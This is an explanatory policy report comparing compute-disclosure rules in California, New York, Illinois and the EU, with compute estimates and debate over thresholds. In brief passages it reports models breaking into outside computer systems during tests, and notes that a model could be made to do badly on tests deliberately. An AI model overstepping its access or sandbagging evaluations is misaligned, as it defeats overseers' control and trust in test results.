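Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

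SB 53 requires a developer to justify redacting a required item, but training compute is not a required item. A developer can therefore leave it out without explanation, so the rule does not help an outsider who wants a compute figure.

#### Confidential summaries on internal use

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing.

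The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Neither the summaries nor the public reports have to include compute, parameters or training data. The state could learn of a dangerous model from a summary before the model is released, but a developer does not have to notify anyone just because it has started a training run above the threshold.

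### Why the legislature chose a light-touch law

SB 53 followed a much stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. In 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the law passed, mistakenly gives the compute threshold in operations per second.

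Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which they published in June 2025. SB 53 adopts some of their recommendations, including public transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

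The committee's analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as using transparency to hold developers accountable. In the law's findings, the legislature argues that better information would increase public trust and help policymakers recognize good safety practices. It also wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Lawmakers narrowed the bill further in response to opposition:

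| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | No requirement |
| Revenue limit for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make rules | Department of Technology can only recommend changes |

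Anthropic supported the bill. It argued that disclosure was better than the prescriptive technical rules in SB 1047, and that the leading companies already published similar material. In its view, the law would stop competition from pushing them to publish less.

#### Does it ask too little?

In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the committee acknowledges that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. The committee also warns that existing model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, vary so much in detail that some models can wrongly appear safer than others. SB 53 lets developers use a model card as their transparency report and decide how much detail to include. Brookings worries that the reports could become boilerplate.

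Brookings also reports concern about a regulatory cliff, where developers stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue to avoid duties. Outsiders would find this hard to notice without a published compute figure.

Several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that lawmakers should focus on the risk of a model instead of the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a highly capable model. The governor's expert group had made the same point and added that revenue limits could bring in large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 is less likely to bring in such companies, because a company must also exceed the compute limit. The concern about small developers remains, since a small company above 10^26 operations has to publish only the seven basic items.

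The same business groups thought other parts of the law were too demanding. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary, worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal them, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty.

These objections do not explain why the law does not require developers to report compute. A developer near the threshold must already estimate its compute to find out whether the law applies, so reporting the estimate would add almost no work. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for leaving out parameter and token counts, but the legislature could have let developers redact them or send them confidentially to the state.

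### The yearly review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

The department must consult researchers, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider the thresholds used in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. Three further criteria concern how well a definition works in practice:

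- **Early determination:** can developers tell whether the law will apply before they start training or deploy a model?
- **Simplicity:** how hard is it to work out whether a model or company is covered?
- **External verifiability:** can someone other than the developer check the answer?

Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders can verify it only roughly. SB 53 makes verification harder than necessary because it does not require developers to publish anything about their chips, model size or amount of data. If the department takes verifiability seriously, it has a reason to recommend that developers publish this information, although its formal task covers only the definitions.

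A test based on capabilities would be closer to what the law aims to address. The Assembly committee notes that training is becoming more efficient, so developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. It expects the department could recommend criteria based on what models can do. Outsiders with access to the model could check the results of such a test, but a developer could only guess them before training. The state would also have to choose the tests and passing scores.

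The review could also lead to a higher compute limit. The department's recommendations should keep the definition focused on models at the frontier. If more than 200 models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, most of them will probably be well behind the frontier. Raising the limit would exclude those models even if some were more dangerous than the frontier models of 2025. The legislature warned in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require additional legislation.

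The department does not appear to have published its first recommendations by early December 2026.

### AB 2013 and the size of training data

California does require information about training data under a separate 2024 law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). As California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) summarizes it, developers must document on their websites the data used to train any generative AI system released since 1 January 2022 and publicly available to Californians. The first documentation was due by 1 January 2026, and developers must also post it before they release a new system or substantially modify an old one. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it covers many models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

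AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including the number of data points they contain. Developers may give the number as a general range, and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The law does not set the ranges or require a common unit. For example, a developer with 15 trillion tokens of text in documents averaging 1,000 tokens could report 15 trillion data points by counting tokens, or 15 billion by counting documents. Neither number would show how often the developer repeated the data during training.

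Other parts of the summary cover where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Like the EU's public summary of training content, these parts are mainly useful to rights holders and consumers, though the EU template does specify tokens and fixed ranges for text. Neither AB 2013 nor SB 53 requires developers to disclose parameters or training compute, so a reader of both sets of documents would still lack the inputs to a scaling law.

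### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the limits of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the training stages that count toward the operations limit. It also requires the same seven items in the transparency report and the same four additional summaries from large developers.

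New York gives developers less time than California to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes an injury. Developers must report within 72 hours of when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version of the New York law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

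#### Registration

The main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain:

- the company's identity and the names under which it does business
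- its main address and the addresses of its New York offices
- its major owners
- three contacts for government inquiries

The list does not include compute, parameters or training data. Companies must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Only companies above the compute limit have to register, so the list should show which large companies consider themselves to have started or completed a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It will not show which model exceeded the limit or by how much.

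The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. It has opened a registration portal with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT will work with a new center at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' safety frameworks.

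#### The power to ask for more

DIGIT can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and require further information in it. Under New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could probably use these powers to ask for training compute, parameter counts and token counts without new legislation. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

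Companies may already need some of these figures for their own records. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises each developer to write a memorandum on whether the law covers it, including the assumptions behind its compute estimate. The statute does not require this memorandum, but having one would help a company explain how it had applied the threshold if DIGIT asked.

From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Unlike California's Department of Technology, it does not have to judge possible definitions by simplicity or external verifiability.

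### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), though another law firm dates the signing to 7 July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as largely modeled on the California and New York laws. Crowell & Moring discusses the act using the same 10^26 threshold.

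The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no such requirement in the other two laws. The audit requirement and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

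According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill that the legislature passed, developers must publish transparency reports and summaries of their risk assessments. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on reporting, retaining and publishing audit results. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Neither these two sources nor the law firms' accounts describe a field for compute, parameters or training data. They are weaker evidence than the wording of the statute, because a summary can omit a detailed reporting item.

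An audit could make the compute trigger more reliable, because an auditor might need to examine a company's compute estimates to check whether it had reported on every model covered by the law. But a compliance audit would not necessarily test what the models can do, and the auditor might publish only a conclusion without the figures behind it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
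|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Compute limit | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue limit for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration as a large developer | No | Yes | Not described in the summaries |
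| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Compute, parameter or token figures | None | None listed; DIGIT can ask for more | None described in the summaries |

### Proposals for stricter rules in California

California has moved closer to independent checks since SB 53 took effect. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework".

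On 18 November, Newsom released further recommendations from a panel of four experts. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel's work is separate from the Department of Technology's review of the definitions.

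CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel is concerned about AI systems that design their own successors. The figure could cover computing power used by models that write code or run experiments for a company's researchers, and it would not necessarily reveal how much went into training any particular model. From 7 December 2026, California legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations.

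## What developers have disclosed under these rules

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their 2026 models describe the training in words and give almost no figures. The EU's public summaries add a broad range for the amount of data. More information is available for some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For two of these, the published figures allow a rough estimate of training compute.

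### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a few short paragraphs. In it, OpenAI describes the datasets as diverse and filtered and says the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but gives no figures for compute, parameters, tokens or hardware time.

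Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, but less than one page covers training data and process. Anthropic lists the kinds of data it used, describes its web crawler and gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review of the model, lists its parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose any of these details.

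Anthropic writes in its card that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its duties under SB 53, a law that applies only to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic therefore seems to count itself among these developers, but it does not identify the model that put it over the threshold.

### The EU summaries

Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, which allows a direct comparison between closed and open models. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its open-weight Apertus 1.5 models.

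| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion | 1 million to 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours | Not applicable | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
| Video | More than 1 million hours | Not applicable | None |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | 28 April 2026 (pre-training) |
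| Parameters | None given | None given | 8 billion and 70 billion, in the models' names |
| Training compute | None given | None given | None given |

All three developers ticked the same box for text, but only the Swiss institute added a number. Any provider could add one, since the European Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

The ranges are just as uninformative across a larger group. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* collects the summaries into one dataset. In a snapshot of 11 entries, Maynard counted six models above 10 trillion text tokens and five between 1 billion and 10 trillion. xAI's Grok 4.5 is in the top range for all four types of data. Maynard found a clearer difference in the types of data used. Google, Meta and OpenAI reported images, audio and video, while the open labs in the dataset reported only text. Apertus 1.5 does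 not fit this pattern, because its training data also included images and audio.

The entries on synthetic data matter because the Commission counts the operations used to generate private training data toward a model's training compute. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic gives only types of model, such as large language models, although the template asks for names. Neither company gives the amount of synthetic data, so outsiders can't estimate this part of the compute total.

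### Estimating compute for open-weight models

For Apertus 1.5, the formula C ≈ 6PD can supply the missing compute figure but can't check a declared one. If each model processed the 17 trillion text tokens once, the results are:

- 8-billion-parameter model: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- 70-billion-parameter model: 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model would be at about 70% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But under the template, developers report the size of the data after processing and before training, which doesn't show how many times they repeated it. The model would reach 10^25 FLOP after 23.8 trillion tokens, or 1.4 passes over the text. Images and audio add more tokens, but the summary doesn't show how many. It also gives one data figure for both model sizes, so the calculation assumes that both were trained on all of the text.

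The Swiss National AI Institute specifies which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it used for its token count. This makes the count easier to compare with others, because another tokenizer could produce a different number from the same text.

Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is closer to the threshold. The company, as quoted by Simon Willison, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Using the active parameter count, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 10% above the threshold, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows, so it is unclear from the public figures whether Inkling is a systemic-risk model. If it is, the open-source exemption from documentation does not apply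 to it.

Using the total parameter count would raise the estimate 24-fold, to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above California's limit. The Model Documentation Form's lack of a field for active parameters would therefore matter for Inkling. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate document on Inkling's training data.

### Outside estimates for closed models

Without parameter and token counts, outsiders have to use the hardware formula to estimate compute. Developers of closed models seldom publish all of the formula's inputs, so outsiders have to infer the missing ones from release dates, typical efficiency and news about data centers.

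*GPT 6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect, dates the start of GPT-6 Astra's training to about January 2026 and the end of its pre-training to about July. If OpenAI used the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips for 180 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 6 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). With 400,000 chips, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^27. Both chip counts are guesses, and the choice between them changes the total far more than rounding to two significant figures would. Such an estimate can show that a model is probably far above 10^25 FLOP, but it is a poor basis for comparing two models above that level.

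The tracker shares its own figures for Astra's parameters, tokens and training time only with institutional clients, so the public can't check how it arrived at them. The estimate for Inkling is better supported because its inputs come from the developer.

### Missing and incomplete summaries

No official register lists the EU summaries. Each provider publishes its own, often in a different place and format. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, lists 80 summaries. It also lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab calls this list preliminary, and its researchers may have missed some summaries.

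The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents the research behind the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss National AI Institute | B+ | A+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | C+ | C+ |
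| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* assessment criticizes Anthropic for describing its data only at a high level and naming no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The template has no field for training compute, so a developer could get a perfect grade without publishing it.

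Many summaries came late. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December 2025, four months after the duty began, that there were no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, which suggests that these powers had more effect than the duty alone. OpenAI completed the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model's release.

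### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, both voluntarily and under legal duties. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Twenty indicators concern data, including its size, sources and processing. Nine concern compute, including hardware, energy use and the amount of computation. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency chapter.

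Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The indicators had changed since 2024, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies also withdrew information they had once published.

AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its model in 2024, but gave neither figure in 2025. Readers can check the two 2024 figures against each other, which the EU summaries do not allow. If the company used H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling, the declared compute would take about 590,000 kilowatt-hours. This is within the disclosed range, though the choice of chip is an assumption.

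Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model itself.

Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information about what happens after release, such as usage policies, so signatories were not much more open about compute and data. The scores date from before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could enforce its rules, so they can't show whether enforcement works, but they provide a baseline for judging later disclosures.

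### What regulators may hold in confidence

Regulators may have access to figures that developers have not published. OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their summaries that they have signed the Code of Practice, so each should hold a completed *Model Documentation Form*, or an equivalent record, that the AI Office can request.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If so, the Commission should already have a compute figure for each model from the compulsory notice, but California's agencies may not have one for either.

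The public may know as much about Apertus as the regulator does. The model's data pipelines and dataset lists are largely public. The Swiss institute has not signed the Code, and it does not have to prepare documentation for the AI Office if the 70-billion-parameter model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and meets the conditions for open-source models.

### The Commission's requests for information

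The AI Office can also demand information that a provider has not volunteered. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first requests to 29 August 2026 and divides them by subject:

- **Safety and security:** how providers protect their models, arrange independent evaluations and monitor models after release. The recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.
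- **Transparency and copyright:** how providers comply with EU copyright rules, with an order to supply detailed summaries of their training data. These requests went to companies that had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Neither description mentions training compute or parameter counts. The Commission could have asked for them, since Article 91 of the Act lets it demand any documentation needed to check compliance with the duties for general-purpose and systemic-risk models.

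The requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman described the exchanges with both companies as close. The number of safety requests is unclear because sources differ on what the figure of more than 30 recipients covers. Boursorama applies it to the transparency and safety requests together, Mondaq applies it to the transparency requests alone, and Arab48 links it to safety and security.

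A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can run its own tests of the model under Article 92.

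## How well the fields work as triggers

The table sets the main rules side by side. The entries for Illinois rest on published summaries of its law.

| | US order and draft rule | EU Model Documentation Form | EU notice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, roughly above 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
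| Training stages counted | Unclear whether stages add up | Not specified in the Form | All, plus private synthetic data | All; no mention of synthetic data | As in California | Not described |
| Compute figure reported | None | Two significant figures | Two significant figures, within 30% | None | None listed | Not described |
| Parameters | None | Total only | Only if the provider contests its classification | None | None listed | Not described |
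| Data | None | Size and description | Only if the provider contests | None | None listed | Not described |
| Test results | Red-team results | None | If the provider contests; full results later, in the Model Report | Summaries from large developers | Summaries from large developers | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | AI Office on request; others get less detail | European Commission | The public | The public | The public |
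| Timing | Quarterly, up to six months ahead | By market release | Within two weeks, usually before training | At deployment | At deployment | Not described |
| Legal status | Order rescinded; rule apparently never final | Duty to document in force; Form voluntary | In force | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

Every rule uses compute to help decide who is covered, but only the EU requires developers to give a regulator the figure. In the US, developers compare their own figure with the threshold, and the authorities learn at most whether a company thinks it exceeds the threshold. If a company concludes that its model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, California officials receive no document they could use to check the calculation.

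The EU notice usually arrives before training, while California and New York require the first public document about a model only at deployment.

### Why a trigger needs little information

A trigger only has to show which side of the threshold a model is on. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the exact counting method is not critical because training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months, so a developer that miscounts by a factor of two, about the most by which the two standard methods disagree, would come under the rule roughly six months early or late.

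Parameter and token counts are unnecessary for the yes-or-no answer, but they let a regulator check it with the 6PD formula.

### Errors near a threshold

Small errors matter close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's 30% margin, a declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with any amount from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A model with any declared figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

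The margin applies to the estimate, not the threshold. If a provider reasonably estimates 9 × 10^24 but the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, the model appears to meet the legal condition even though nobody has sent a notice. The AI Office could discover this by requesting the compute and hardware entries in the Model Documentation Form. But open-source providers need the Form only for models above the threshold, so for their models the Office would have to rely on its general power to demand information.

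The choice of estimation method can also decide whether a provider must notify. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on model design with estimates based on hardware in 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the design-based estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25 and the provider would have to notify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider could use the lower figure and not notify, as long as it believed the true amount was at most 1.17 × 10^25.

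#### Deliberate under-reporting

Comparing two estimates catches careless errors more easily than fraud. A dishonest provider could adjust all its figures to agree, and the regulator could not disprove them without access to the hardware or independent records. Cloud companies hold suitable records, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or the companies.

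They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could produce false alarms, because a model that benefits from distillation or better data would look much like one whose developer had hidden half its training compute.

### One model, several totals

A model can be above or below a threshold depending on what the rule counts, even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a developer uses:

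- 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training
- 1.5 × 10^25 to update the model's parameters during reinforcement learning
- 1 × 10^25 to generate the model's answers for that reinforcement learning
- 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data with another model

| What the rule counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| All parameter updates | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
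| All parameter updates and the model's own answers | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of these and the private synthetic data | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last row follows the EU's counting method. California counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating the answers, so the developer could defend using the count in either the second or the third row. The EU's threshold is lower, so this model would exceed it by all four counts. A model a tenth of the size would be below 10^25 FLOP by the first two counts and above it by the other two.

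Generating the answers a model learns from can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during training took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

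Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to remeasure its compute each time. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024, because post-training made up roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote with Erben, instead recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

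That study would still leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, treating it like a dataset written by people. One reason is that the compute used to generate it can be hard to estimate. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is unknown. But excluding such data would let a developer avoid reporting work by moving it from training into data generation.

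Models built from other models pose a similar problem. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU method counts at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest of the starting models, because combining models adds less capability than the summed compute suggests. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

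### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it cheaply before training, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. A developer using a given method also can't cut compute without making the model less capable, whereas it could deliberately make a model do badly on a test.

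A compute threshold also spares most small organizations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model, although the cost of a given amount of compute falls every year.

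They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but all three relationships are imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use a threshold as an initial filter that leads to notices, tests and risk assessments. They want the test results to determine which safety measures a model needs, apart from a few precautions such as protecting its weights against theft.

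### Objections to compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejected this approach in a 2024 paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". According to Erben and colleagues, she also argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis, and that a fixed number quickly becomes obsolete.

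Developers have several ways to gain capability without a matching increase in counted compute:

- **Better algorithms and data** reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.
- **Distillation** gives a smaller model some of a large one's abilities, and the EU count leaves out the large model's training.
- **Fine-tuning** typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, but can change what a model does.
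- **Inference-time compute** improves answers by letting a finished model work longer or try several solutions. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing threshold regimes impose no duty based on it.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP without those techniques.

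### Does the first-filter argument hold?

The usual reply to these objections is that a first filter can be crude because closer checks follow. This reply works well for models that exceed the threshold but pose little risk. In the EU, their providers can contest the classification, and in California a small developer only has to publish a short report.

The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the later checks never begin. In the EU, the Commission can remedy this by designating a model as having systemic risk whatever its compute, and Erben and colleagues rely on this power in their answer to Hooker. But officials have to notice the model first, and by then its developer may already have released it. California and New York have no comparable power to bring a model below the threshold under their frontier laws.

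How well a compute threshold works also depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It can still do this despite better algorithms and longer inference if all developers adopt them, because the models trained with the most compute should still tend to be the most advanced. Heim and Koessler similarly doubt that post-training will let models overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

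A fixed threshold becomes less effective each year if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone cause a particular kind of harm. California's law partly has this aim, since it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. Better defences could offset some of the growing danger, but they won't necessarily improve as fast.

Even ranking models by training compute could fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones through post-training that takes little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, although GPT-5 appears to have taken less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. *Beyond Training*, which argues for rules on inference as well, still describes training compute as a useful way to pre-screen models.

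### How many models exceed the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
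|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They produced these figures by projecting the total compute available for AI, assuming that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and dividing that share between large and small models in line with past patterns. Their intervals contained all the observed counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

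The medians are probably too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models. But not every model counted falls under EU or US rules. Some may never be available in either market, and the forecast includes image and video models that may not count as general-purpose.

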